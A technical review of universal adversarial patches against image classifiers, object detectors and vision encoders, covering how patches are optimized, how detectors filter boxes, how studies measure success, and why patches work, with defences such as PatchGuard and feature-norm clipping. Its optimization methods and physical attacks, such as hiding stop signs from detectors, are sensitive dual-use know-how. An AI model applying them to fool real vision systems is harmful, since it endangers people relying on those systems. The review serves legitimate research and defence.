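# Universal adversarial patches against image classifiers and object detectors

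## What a universal adversarial patch is, and what it attacks

A universal adversarial patch is a small picture that makes a computer-vision model err on almost any scene in which it appears. The attacker computes it once, then prints it or pastes it into image files without recomputing it for each scene. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch*, with a sticker that made an image classifier label a photo of a banana on a table as a toaster. Most later work attacks either classifiers or object detectors. A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, while a detector draws a labelled box around each object, which is closer to what a driverless car needs.

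### From faint noise to a visible patch

Patches are one type of adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err, although a person would take it for a valid input. The best-known ones are photographs with faint noise added to every pixel. The attacker searches for the noise that most raises the probability of a wrong label, under a limit on its strength, such as a small maximum change to any pixel value. This noise is fitted to one photograph, so each new photograph needs a new search.

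Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single layer of noise could work on most photographs. If k(x) is the label that a network gives to image x, they wanted one pattern v such that

k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of natural images, with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ.

The second condition caps the size of v. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition to v that would change it, makes that addition, and shrinks the result back under the cap. They computed patterns from 10,000 images and tested them on 50,000 others, with a cap of 10 per pixel value. The brightest value in an average image is about 250. Across six networks, the patterns changed the label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the unseen images. The patterns also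 partly transferred between networks. The pattern from VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five, while some other pairings stayed near 40%. These figures count any changed label as a success, including a change from one wrong label to another.

Noise over the whole image has a practical drawback. The attacker must control every pixel, which usually means access to the image file or the camera's output. A patch gives up invisibility and needs only a piece of the scene. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, a survey, express this with a masking equation, which in slightly different letters reads

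x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p.

Here x is the original image, p holds the colours of the patch, and multiplication is pixel by pixel. The mask M is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, so the patch completely replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the others unchanged.

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a square patch of 50 by 50 covers 2,500 of 50,176 pixels, about 5%. The mask restricts changes to those pixels but lets them take any value, so a pixel whose value was 120 can become anything from 0 to 255. Under the noise limit of 10, that pixel would have stayed between 110 and 130, but all the other pixels could have changed by up to 10 as well. A model that resists faint noise may therefore have no protection against a patch. Brown and colleagues made this point in arguing that defences against small changes are not enough.

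### How an attacker computes a patch

The equation above leaves open where the patch goes and at what size and angle. Brown and colleagues put these choices into a patch application operator, A(p, x, l, t). It takes the patch p, applies a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of scale, and pastes the result into image x at location l. For a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen wrong label ŷ, they look for the patch that maximizes

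E [ log Pr( ŷ | A(p, x, l, t) ) ],

where E stands for the average over random images, locations and transformations. Averaging over images is what makes the patch universal, since a pattern that depended on one background would score badly on the others. An image-specific patch leaves this average out. It has only one scene to deal with and is usually the stronger attack at a given size.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced the averaging over transformations in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) and named it expectation over transformation. Earlier adversarial examples often stopped working after a slight change of viewpoint. To address this, they drew new random rotations, shifts, scales and brightness levels at every step and optimized the average result. They tested the method on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, using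 faint changes rather than patches. On average, 96.4% of random transformations of an altered photograph still produced the chosen wrong label. The classifier also labelled a 3D-printed turtle with a computed surface pattern as "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball as "espresso" in 59 of 100.

Covering a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image. The method also accounts only for effects that researchers simulate, so Athalye and colleagues had to include camera noise and the printer's colour errors for their printed objects.

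The search itself is gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, with the roles exchanged. In training, the images stay fixed and the network's weights change. Here the weights stay frozen and the pixels of the patch change. At each step the attacker draws a batch of images, pastes the patch into each at a random place, size and angle, and runs the model. A loss function turns the outputs into one number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. Because pasting, rotating and scaling are all differentiable operations, the chain rule gives the effect of each patch pixel on that number. The attacker then nudges every pixel in the direction that lowers the loss:

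p ← clip( p − η · average gradient ),

with η a small step size. Clipping forces each pixel back into the range of valid colours. Without it the calculation can end in numbers that no printer or screen can show. The loop stops after a set number of steps or when the loss no longer falls much, and the attacker then tries the patch on images that played no part in the search.

### What the attacked models output

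A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of class i, with score z_i, is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j. The probabilities add up to one, so raising one lowers the total of the others. To cause a misclassification, an attacker only has to raise the score of one wrong class above that of the correct class.

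An attacker has to deal with far more outputs from a detector than from a classifier. A one-stage detector predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) presented the standard early example, YOLOv2, which many patch experiments attacked. The network shrinks the image by a factor of 32 into a grid of cells, 13 by 13 for an input of 416 by 416 pixels. Each cell predicts five boxes, which makes 845 candidates for one image. The network predicts these boxes by adjusting five typical shapes, which Redmon and Farhadi derived by clustering the boxes in their training data.

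For each box, the network outputs four numbers for position and size, an objectness score for whether the box contains any object, and a probability for each class, assuming it does. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) attacked a version with a 19 by 19 grid and 80 classes. Each cell has five boxes, so the network outputs 5 × (5 + 80) = 425 numbers per cell and 1,805 candidate boxes per image.

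The detector filters these boxes, nearly all of which are empty, in two steps. First, it multiplies each box's objectness by its highest class probability and discards the box if the product falls below the confidence threshold. A box with objectness 0.6 and a "person" probability of 0.7 scores 0.42. If a patch lowers the objectness to 0.1, the score drops to 0.07 and the detector discards the box, even though the class probability hasn't changed. Second, non-maximum suppression removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box where several boxes of the same class overlap heavily. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together.

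An attacker who wants to hide an object has to suppress the duplicate boxes as well as the best one, because a neighbouring box can take its place. Eykholt and colleagues therefore minimised the highest "stop sign" probability in any box of any cell. They discarded only boxes that scored below 0.1, whereas they give YOLOv2's default threshold as 0.25. This made their test harder to pass, because a sign that scored 0.2 still counted as detected.

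A two-stage detector first proposes regions that may contain objects, then classifies them. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a convolutional network computes a feature map of the whole image. A small region proposal network slides over this map and, at each position, considers nine reference boxes called anchors, in three sizes and three proportions. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 anchors. The network gives each anchor an objectness score and a correction to its position and size. Non-maximum suppression then removes proposals that overlap a better one by more than 0.7 IoU, which leaves about 2,000. In the standard setting, the 300 best go on to the second stage, which uses the features inside each proposal to classify it as one of the object classes or as background, and refines the box again. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning*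 (2026) still recommends the design for work that needs high precision.

An object can thus go undetected by Faster R-CNN at either stage, because no good proposal covers it or because the classifier labels the proposal as background. How much an attack on the first stage can achieve depends on how many proposals reach the classifier. When Ren and colleagues chose proposals at random instead of by objectness ranking, with no attack involved, accuracy fell from 55.1% to 44.6% with 100 proposals and hardly changed with 1,000. A patch that only scrambled the ranking would presumably do little harm to a detector that keeps many proposals.

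Detectors of the DETR family have neither grid nor anchors. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original DETR. A convolutional network again computes a feature map, and a transformer then relates every position of the map to every other. The model uses a fixed set of 100 learned vectors, called object queries, to extract information from the result. *MDETR* (2021), which builds on DETR, describes the queries as slots for the model to fill. Each slot receives either a box and a class or the label "no object". In training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one slot, so the model learns not to produce duplicates and needs no non-maximum suppression. On COCO, a standard detection dataset, DETR and a Faster R-CNN of similar size both had an overall average precision of 42.0. DETR was better on large objects (61.1 against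 53.4) and worse on small ones (20.5 against 26.6).

To hide an object from DETR, a patch has to change the object's slot to "no object" without another slot detecting it. The transformer lets a patch in one corner of the image directly affect predictions about the opposite corner. Convolutional detectors are not strictly local either, since each position of Faster R-CNN's proposal network draws on an area 171 or 228 pixels wide, depending on the underlying network. DETR-style detectors have also become more varied since 2020. *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) reviews variants that train faster or do better on small objects. Some variants first select promising boxes in the image and build the queries from them, and *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) replaced the one-to-one pairing with a rule based on overlap. Because of these differences, a result on one variant may not hold for another.

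### What the attacker wants and knows

An attack on a classifier aims to produce a wrong label, either a particular one (a targeted attack) or any at all (an untargeted attack). An attack on a detector can make it miss an object that is present (a vanishing attack), detect an object that isn't there, or change an object's label while leaving its box in place. The patch may lie on the object under attack or elsewhere in the scene. Off-object attacks are harder because the patch cannot cover or alter any part of the object. Patches made for classifiers rarely work on detectors. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the difference in task, because a patch that is more salient than everything else in the picture can determine a classifier's single label but does not change a detector's other boxes.

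In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients and can run the search described above directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have them, but usage of the term varies. Wiyatno and colleagues use it for an attacker who can observe the model's outputs and so could improve a patch by trial and error. Brown and colleagues use it for a test in which they computed a patch on four classifiers and tried it on a fifth, which they had not used in the search. Most patch studies follow this second usage. The model that supplies the gradients is called the surrogate, and success on a model or dataset outside the search is called transfer. The meaning of "universal" also varies. Sharma and colleagues apply it to attacks that do not depend on the image or the model, but a patch that works on every scene can still fail on every model except the one it was computed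 on.

### How studies measure success

Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the real object enough, often with an IoU of at least 0.5. Suppose two photographs show four people, A and B in the first and C and D in the second. The detector has a confidence threshold of 0.4 and mistakes a lamp post in the first photograph for a person.

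| Candidate box | Score without patch | Score with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Person B | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Lamp post | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Person C | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Person D | no box | no box |

Without the patch, three of four people clear the threshold and recall is 75%. With it, only A does, and recall is 25%.

Average precision does not depend on a single threshold. In its simplest form, one ranks all boxes by score, adds up the precision at each correct box and divides by the number of real objects. Without the patch, the correct boxes rank 1, 2 and 4, so average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.69. With the patch, they rank 1, 3 and 4, so it is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.60. It falls only slightly although two people have vanished, because the boxes for B and C still exist at low scores. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of this figure over all classes.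 It also depends heavily on the overlap rule. On COCO, Redmon and Farhadi's table lists an mAP for YOLOv2 of 44.0 with the 0.5 rule and 21.6 as an average over stricter rules up to 0.95.

Attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attack reaches its goal, and researchers choose what counts as a case in each study. In the example, the patch hid two of the three people the detector had found before, a rate of 67%. The rate is 75% if we count everyone who goes undetected, including D, and 50% if we count photographs in which nobody is detected. Eykholt and colleagues counted video frames without a detected stop sign, which made up 202 of 236 frames, or 85.6%, in one indoor trial. Their count would include any frame in which the detector would also have missed an ordinary sign.

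### What different kinds of study can show

Much of the apparent disagreement about patches comes from comparing studies that measured different things. The most common design is the digital experiment, in which researchers paste a patch into stored images. These experiments are inexpensive and allow large samples and proper controls. Brown and colleagues, for example, used 400 test images for each patch size and compared their patches with a plain picture of a toaster. Digital experiments can show how strongly a patch affects a given model, but not whether it still works when printed and photographed in daylight.

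Filmed trials address this, usually on a small scale. In the stop-sign trials, the camera started 30 feet from the sign and recorded several seconds of video. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the evidence from 236 frames is closer to that from one trial than from 236 independent trials.

Transfer tests run a finished patch on other models. If it works, it exploits something the models share, but a failure is harder to interpret because a better-optimized patch might have worked. Mechanistic analyses examine the model's internals, or change one component at a time, to find out why a small region can determine the output. Their explanations apply primarily to the models examined. Human ratings measure whether people notice a patch or find it natural, not its effect on the model. Large benchmarks and simulated scenes test many patches and detectors under identical conditions, which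 separate studies almost never do, but the results are only as realistic as the rendering of the patch in the scene.

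## Experiments on image classifiers: the original patch and its successors

The first experiments with universal patches were digital tests on networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most later work followed their pattern, including reporting how attack success varied with patch size.

### The toaster patch

Brown and colleagues used five image classifiers: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They optimized the patch to maximize the expected log-probability of the target class, "toaster", over random images, locations and transformations. Because the objective uses a logarithm, raising the probability of "toaster" from 0.001 to 0.01 on one image counts as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1 on another. Improving the patch therefore raises the objective much more on images where it still fails than on images where it already works.

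"Adversarial Patch" compared four conditions. The first tested a patch on the same network used to compute it. The second used a single patch computed on all five networks together and averaged its success over the five. Such a patch cannot rely on a quirk of one network, because it is also optimized to fool the other four. The third was a black-box test, with the patch computed on four networks and tested on the held-out fifth. The fourth was a control in which an ordinary picture of a toaster was pasted in the same way.

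With 400 test images for each patch size, and the patch at a random location in each, a success rate of 90% has a sampling error of about plus or minus three percentage points, and a rate of 50% about five. Those margins cover only the choice of images and do not include how much success would vary if one repeated the search from a different starting pattern or aimed at a class other than toaster.

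Larger patches succeeded more often. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, later estimated from the published curves that a white-box patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. A square of that area has sides nearly a third as long as the image's. The picture of a real toaster did far worse than the computed patches. This was the most important control because a photograph with a large toaster pasted into it does contain a toaster, so a classifier that reports one is hardly wrong. The gap between the two curves is the part of the effect that depends on the computed pattern. A blank square would have been less useful, because covering part of a photograph rarely makes a network choose "toaster" out of 1,000 labels.

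Brown and colleagues also tried to make the patch look harmless. One way to do this is to start from an ordinary picture and limit how far each pixel can change. For the disguised patch they tested, they instead penalized the overall difference from a tie-dye pattern and cut the patch into the shape of a peace sign. The disguised patch kept much of its effectiveness but had to cover more of the image, about 35% for a similar success rate according to Karmon and colleagues.

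In the best-known result, the patch was printed as a sticker and placed on a table with a banana and a notebook. VGG16 labelled a photograph of the table as "banana" with 97% confidence without the sticker, and as "toaster" with 99% confidence with it. VGG16 was one of the five networks used to create the patch, so this was a white-box attack, and it still worked after the patch was printed and photographed. The evidence is two photographs and a video, with no count of attempts. The printable version comes with advice to keep the sticker within 20 degrees of upright.

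The printed patch did less well in a harder test, when the researchers held it in front of Demitasse, a third-party phone application whose model they had not used. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. The researchers suggest that the result may have been weak because they had not corrected the patch for the colours that a printer can reproduce. But the application's model was also unknown, so the patch may simply have failed to transfer to it, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

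### LaVAN: two per cent of the image

Karmon and colleagues dropped the requirement that a patch work when printed, rotated or scaled, and asked how small a visible patch could be and still work without covering the main object. They attacked Inception-v3 with a patch of 42 by 42 pixels on images of 299 by 299, just under 2% of the area.

Their loss has two parts. If z is the raw score that the network gives to a class before the softmax, they look for the patch that maximizes

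z_target(x′) − z_source(x′),

where x′ is the image with the patch and the source is the label that the network gave before. The first term pulls the target class up and the second pushes the original class down.

Maximizing the log-probability that Brown and colleagues used also raises the target's score and lowers the others, but the strength of each effect depends on the current probabilities. The derivative with respect to the target's score is 1 − p_target, and with respect to any other class's score it is minus that class's probability. If the network begins with 97% on "banana" and almost nothing on the target, the derivatives are about +1 for the target and −0.97 for "banana", nearly the same as in LaVAN. Once the target has reached 90%, the derivative for its score has shrunk to 0.1, whereas in LaVAN it is still 1. Karmon and colleagues report that working with raw scores speeds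 up the search.

LaVAN ran its search under two rules about colour, a distinction that is easy to miss in the headline figures. In what it calls the network domain, patch values may go beyond the range that any image can have, which the paper likens to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. In the image domain, values are clipped to that range.

Their first experiment tested image-specific patches, with out-of-range values only. They drew random combinations of an image, a target class and a location near a corner, and ran up to 10,000 steps on each. In 79% of cases the network ended with at least 90% confidence in the target. The number of trials is uncertain because they first state 100 combinations, then give the 79% as a share of 110, and later report 75 successes out of 100. The true rate is presumably between 75% and 79%, and the difference does not affect the argument.

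These patches were extremely fragile. Shifting a patch by a single pixel made the network predict the original label again with high confidence. A patch also failed when moved to another image, unless a strip of its original surroundings moved with it.

For the universal version, Karmon and colleagues drew a random image from a set of 100 and a random location at every step. They stopped when the target class had reached 90% confidence 30 times in a row. They made patches for 14 target classes under both colour rules and pasted each patch into the bottom right corner of 100 unseen images.

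| LaVAN patch, about 2% of the image | Target at 90% confidence or more | Target ranked first | Original label gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-specific, out-of-range values | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Universal, out-of-range values | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Universal, valid colours | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

Only the last row describes patches made entirely of valid colours. A patch of this kind, placed in a corner and covering less than a fiftieth of the image, caused the model to assign the patch's target label to about three in four photographs. That is a strong result for a single white-box model. LaVAN gives no figure for image-specific patches in valid colours, so the table has no fourth row.

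In a separate test, the researchers moved the universal out-of-range patches across each test image, two pixels at a time. On average, the target reached 90% confidence at 83% of locations, compared with 43% in the corner test. The paper does not explain the difference. The bottom right corner may be a poor place for a patch. If so, the table understates how well these patches work elsewhere.

The choice of target made an even larger difference. For the patches in valid colours, Karmon and colleagues list the average score of each target class on some forty kinds of photograph. The baseball patch scored above 0.9 on nearly all of them, while the volcano patch never exceeded 0.49 and mostly stayed below 0.2. On some photographs, almost no patch worked. On pictures of academic gowns, the baseball patch averaged 0.18 and the others close to zero. Karmon and colleagues guess, from a handful of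 classes, that a small square can show the stitching of a baseball but not the overall shape of a volcano. The success rate for one target, such as toaster, may be a poor guide to the rate for another.

LaVAN also disputes Brown and colleagues' explanation of why a patch overrides the rest of the scene, and the success rates alone are not enough to resolve the disagreement.

### What universality costs

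Brown and colleagues illustrate how much easier it is to attack a single image with an extreme case, an earlier attack on 32-by-32-pixel photographs that changed the labels of most images by altering one pixel, or 0.1% of the image. According to Karmon and colleagues, that attack worked on about 70% of images when any wrong label would do, and on 20% to 30% when the attacker wanted a particular one.

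Comparing the single pixel with a patch that needs 10% of the image, a hundredfold difference in area, exaggerates how much extra area universality requires. The single pixel had to work at one position in one tiny image, usually near the centre, and the 70% figure counted any misclassification as a success. The toaster patch had to produce one chosen label on any photograph, at any position and over a range of angles and sizes.

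The first two rows of the LaVAN table come closer to a fair test, because they share the same network, patch size and colour rule. At this size, making a patch work on all images instead of one mainly reduced confidence. The share of highly confident results fell from 79% to 43%, while the share in which the target label came first barely changed, from 91% to 89%. With about 100 trials in the first row, the two-point difference is too small to be meaningful, but the 36-point difference is not. The match is still imperfect, since the image-specific patches had random targets and the universal ones had 14 fixed targets.

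Both patches are universal, so universality cannot explain the whole gap in size between LaVAN's 2% and the toaster patch's 10%. Part of the gap comes from the toaster patch's stricter success rate, 90% instead of 74%. Much of the rest is probably because Karmon and colleagues' patches did not have to survive rotation or rescaling and had to fool only one network. A patch that must work when printed and placed imprecisely needs to be larger than one that a program inserts at exactly the right size.

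Attackers who design a patch for a single image can also make it hard to notice. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) describes a white-box, targeted attack that does this. For each image, the attack first looks for a place that matters to the classifier and has enough texture to hide changes from a person. It starts from the pixels already there, penalizes visible differences, and changes each pixel's brightness and saturation while keeping its base colour. The patches are hard to see, although they cover 14% of the image, more than the toaster patch needed. The maker of a universal patch cannot take any of these steps, because the background is not known in advance.

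### Measurements since 2024

Later researchers mostly tried to make patches less conspicuous or better at fooling unfamiliar models. In *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Chou and colleagues (2024) list three patch attacks on classifiers from 2020 to 2022, one white-box and two black-box. They conclude that patch attacks in general do fairly well on white-box models but poorly on others, and are easy to notice. In their own work, they returned to changes spread over the image.

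Kumar and Agarwal (2026) compared several networks in *The Unseen Adversaries*. They took ten universal patches from the published collection ImageNet-Patch and pasted them into 5,000 validation images from 100 ImageNet classes. The patches were computed on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, so the test is white-box for these three networks.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy with patch | Attack success, patch | Attack success, patch and Gaussian noise |
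|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 64.6% | 8.4% | 26.3% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 46.1% | 78.3% |
| SqueezeNet | 66.6% | 10.5% | 58.0% | 77.9% |

AlexNet misclassified more than 91% of the patched images, yet the attack success rate is only 26%. The success rate must therefore count something narrower than all errors, most likely the cases in which the network gave the patch's target label. If so, most of AlexNet's errors were labels other than the target. Some of those errors may have occurred simply because the patch covered part of the photograph, but the results include no test with a plain square of the same size, so one cannot say how many.

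The last column shows the results after Kumar and Agarwal added random noise to the patched images. Accuracy dropped further, to 3.4% for ResNet-18. That drop is hard to interpret on its own, because noise alone also causes errors and the comparison has no column for noise without a patch. The rise in attack success is better evidence. Random noise should not favour one particular wrong label, so if the rate counts target labels, the noise made the networks more susceptible to the patch. Tests on clean images would then understate the danger from a patch seen through a poor camera.

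These white-box figures come from a 2026 paper, but the networks date from 2012 to 2016. On the study's other seven networks, the patches were a transfer attack and had a weaker effect. ResNet-50 fell from 82.7% to 60.9% accuracy, with an attack success rate of 7%. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, lost about two percentage points, with a success rate below 1%. This does not show that newer models are safe, because the experiment did not include patches computed on them. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patches transferred from convolutional networks made transformers miss people in 40% to more than 99% of images, depending on how the model had been pre-trained. That task was easier for the attacker, who needed to make only one class disappear, and the count includes people the model would have missed without a patch.

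### Large pretrained encoders

Many current systems use an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, instead of a classifier with a fixed list of labels. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its description receive similar vectors. It can then classify a photograph by encoding a phrase such as "an image of a dog" for every possible class and picking the phrase whose vector is closest to the photograph's. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, often use the same encoders.

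An attacker can target the encoder directly, without choosing any label. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, search for a pattern that makes the vector of the altered image as unlike the vector of the original as possible, on average over ImageNet. Most of their work concerns faint noise over the whole image, but they also computed universal patches. In these, the mask is part of the search. Each of its values may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the patch can be partly transparent, and nothing fixes its outline in advance. What keeps it small is a penalty: the search minimizes

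similarity(altered, original) + α · (sum of the mask) + β · (roughness of mask and pattern).

A larger α penalizes area more heavily. The researchers ran the search with pools of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP encoders as surrogates. At each step the algorithm used only a quarter of the pool, favoring encoders that the pattern had not yet fooled. They then tested the patches on nine encoders outside the pools, using eight image datasets.

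Their success rate is the relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. By this measure the patches reached 49.9% with the small pool, 55.9% with the middle one and 96.0% with the large one. On ImageNet alone, the large pool gave 99.9%, which means the encoders did no better than guessing. The same holds for CIFAR-10, where the rate was 88.6%. Guessing among its ten classes gives 10% accuracy, and a fall from 90% to 10% is a success rate of 88.9%.

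Large encoders are clearly not immune, and the results are more striking because they are black-box. How alarming they are depends on the size of the patch, but Huang and colleagues lowered α, the penalty on patch area, as they enlarged the pool, from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ and then to 1 × 10⁻⁵. The step from the middle pool to the large one therefore doubled the number of surrogates and halved the penalty. In their faint-noise experiments, where the limit on strength was the same for all pools, going from 32 to 64 encoders raised average success only from 73.6% to 75.6%. The 40-point increase for patches is therefore probably due more to a larger or more opaque patch than to the extra surrogates. The table of patch results gives no areas, so the 96% result cannot be compared by patch size with the toaster patch, which covered 10% of the image, or LaVAN, which covered 2%.

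The same caution applies to their test of FARE and TeCoA, two encoders with extra training against faint noise. The training worked against universal noise, with FARE losing 13.4% of its accuracy and TeCoA 6.6%. It made no visible difference against the patch, which caused losses of 96.2% and 95.8%. This agrees with the 2017 warning that defences against small changes do not carry over to patches, but a patch that hides most of the picture would defeat any encoder. Pasting an unrelated photograph through the same mask would show how much of the loss comes from the computed pattern, as the picture of a toaster did for Brown and colleagues.

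## Explanations of why a small region can decide the output

Researchers have attributed a small patch's influence to the task networks are trained on, the way networks add up evidence, and features that many images share. Each explanation accounts for a different part of the effect.

### The salience hypothesis

Brown and colleagues argue that a network has to learn to pick out the most salient item in a photograph, because a photograph may contain several items but only one label counts as correct in training. They think a patch works because it is much more salient to the network than any real object. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defence, gives nearly the same reason, that networks put too much weight on salient local features.

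The hypothesis fits the finding that a computed patch is better than a photograph of a toaster at making a classifier output "toaster". It also led Brown and colleagues to predict that a detector would label the patch as a toaster and process the rest of the picture normally. Later patches contradicted the prediction about the rest of the picture by suppressing detections of objects elsewhere in the scene.

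A direct test of the hypothesis would train the same network twice, once with one label per image and once with all the correct labels, and then compare the patches. Some indirect evidence comes from *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018), which attacked a network trained on PASCAL VOC, where one image can have several labels. Ordinary universal patches still reached their target in 92.6% to 100% of test images, depending on the target class. The attack therefore probably does not require a dataset with one label per image. But the test did not measure whether the scores of the real objects fell, which is what the hypothesis is about.

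Explaining a patch's success by its salience also requires a definition of "salient" that does not depend on that success. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because the only evidence that the patch is salient is that it determines the output.

### Evidence without an upper limit

Many convolutional classifiers average evidence from different parts of the image, and one extreme value can distort an average. ResNet-50 turns a 224×224-pixel image into a 7×7 grid of cells, each with a list of features. The network averages the 49 lists, and a final linear layer converts the result into class scores. Both steps are linear, so each class score is, apart from a constant, the average of 49 local scores, one per cell.

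Suppose each of the 49 cells in a clean photograph gives 10 units to "banana" and none to "toaster". An attacker who controls one cell can remove its 10 units, but the other 48 still give "banana" 480, so the attacker's cell must give "toaster" more than 480. If the attacker controls nine cells, the other 40 give "banana" 400, and each of the nine needs to give "toaster" only a little over 44.4.

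An ordinary network sets no fixed limit on the score a single cell can give a class. Suppose the limit were 20 units, and each of the 49 cells normally gave the correct class 10 units. An attacker would then need to control 17 cells, which could give another class up to 340 units, more than the 320 that the remaining 32 cells give the correct class. With 16 cells, the attacker would fall short, with at most 320 units against 330.

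The number of cells that a patch can affect depends on the receptive field, the region of the image that influences one cell. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives ResNet-50's receptive field as 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the whole image. Even a small patch therefore lies inside the receptive field of most cells.

In one experiment, researchers attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image. They worked out which label each cell would have given on its own and counted how many of those labels were wrong.

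| Dataset | Wrong local labels, clean | Wrong local labels, with patch | Attacked images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 84.4% | 99.9% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 15.3% | 56.4% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 67.0% | 95.5% |

On ImageNette, almost 44% of the cells still gave the right label under attack, yet nearly every image was misclassified. A cell with a huge score counts for more than a cell with a small one, so the number of wrong cells does not alone determine the image's label. Xiang and colleagues also plotted the local scores and found extremely large values for the wrong class, as expected from the averaging argument.

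### What happens when the evidence has a limit

If this explanation is right, a network that restricts both the number of affected cells and their weight should resist patches. Xiang and colleagues built such a defence on BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 with smaller filters and a receptive field of only 17 by 17 pixels. Along one side of the grid, a patch can affect at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

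cells. Here p is the width of the patch, r the width of the receptive field and s the distance in pixels between the centres of neighbouring fields. The brackets mean rounding up. A patch 39 pixels wide covers about 3% of a 224-pixel image. With r = 17 and s = 8, it can affect a block of 7 by 7 cells in a grid of about 26 by 26, or roughly 7% of them. With ResNet-50's values, r = 483 and s = 32, the formula gives 17, more than the 7 cells that the grid has.

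The defence first sets negative local scores to zero, so that a patch cannot subtract evidence from the true class. For each class, it then deletes the block of w by w cells with the most evidence and adds up the rest. Suppose the patch's block contributes e to the "toaster" score and the rest of the image contributes t. The deleted block's total, e′, is at least e. The remaining score, t + e − e′, is therefore at most t, so even a very strong patch cannot raise the "toaster" score above the evidence in the rest of the image.

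The true class can lose at most the cells in the patch's block and those in the strongest remaining block. If it still scores highest for every position of the patch, no patch of that size can change the label, and the defence certifies the image. For patches covering 3% of the image, Xiang and colleagues certified 83.0% of ImageNette images but only 19.7% of ImageNet images. The defence also reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet images substantially, to 54.1%.

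In the same tests, an earlier defence that capped each cell's contribution without deleting a block certified 3.1% of ImageNet images. The cap limits the attack's effect, but often not tightly enough to guarantee the right label. Certification is also a worst-case calculation, so actual attacks may fail on many uncertified images. *DetectorGuard* (2021) also uses BagNet and capped features to protect object detectors.

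The proof shows that limiting local evidence is enough to stop a patch, but it does not explain how patches fool ordinary networks. In those networks, a patch's influence is spread much less evenly than a receptive field of 483 pixels suggests.

### How far a patch's influence spreads

*Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) bases its explanation on the fact that each feature-map cell responds mainly to the centre of its receptive field. In theory, the receptive field widens in proportion to the number of layers, but the part with real influence widens only with the square root of that number, and its influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve. A patch therefore has little effect on distant cells and has to change the output by producing very strong features in the cells near it.

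They also estimated how strong these features must be. A change in a cell's features helps the attacker most when it points towards the target class and away from the original one. If the two directions are at right angles, the gain is √2 times the length of the change. For a grid of 49 cells, a successful patch then requires

(largest change in any cell) / (average length of a clean feature vector) > (49 / √2) × (that cell's share of the total change).

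If the whole effect fell on one cell, the ratio would have to exceed about 35. For ResNet-50, Yu and colleagues measured an effective radius of 71 pixels, which spreads the effect over several cells and lowers the minimum ratio to 2.2. When they placed patches covering 5% of the image at random locations, the ratio exceeded this minimum in 99.2% of the images. A real patch therefore falls between the extremes of the banana example, in which the effect either depends on a single cell or disturbs all 49 equally.

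The average ratio also rose with depth, from 1.05 in an early stage of the network to 1.80, 2.98 and finally 3.39, so the disturbance seems to build up as it passes through the layers. The measurements agree with the theory, but the theory predicts only a minimum, which is easy to satisfy, and its derivation assumes that features align perfectly with their classes.

A stronger test of whether long feature vectors cause the error is to shorten them. Yu and colleagues added a step that shortens any feature vector longer than a set multiple of the average, without changing its direction. Networks with this step resisted white-box universal patches better, which suggests that the long vectors help cause the error.

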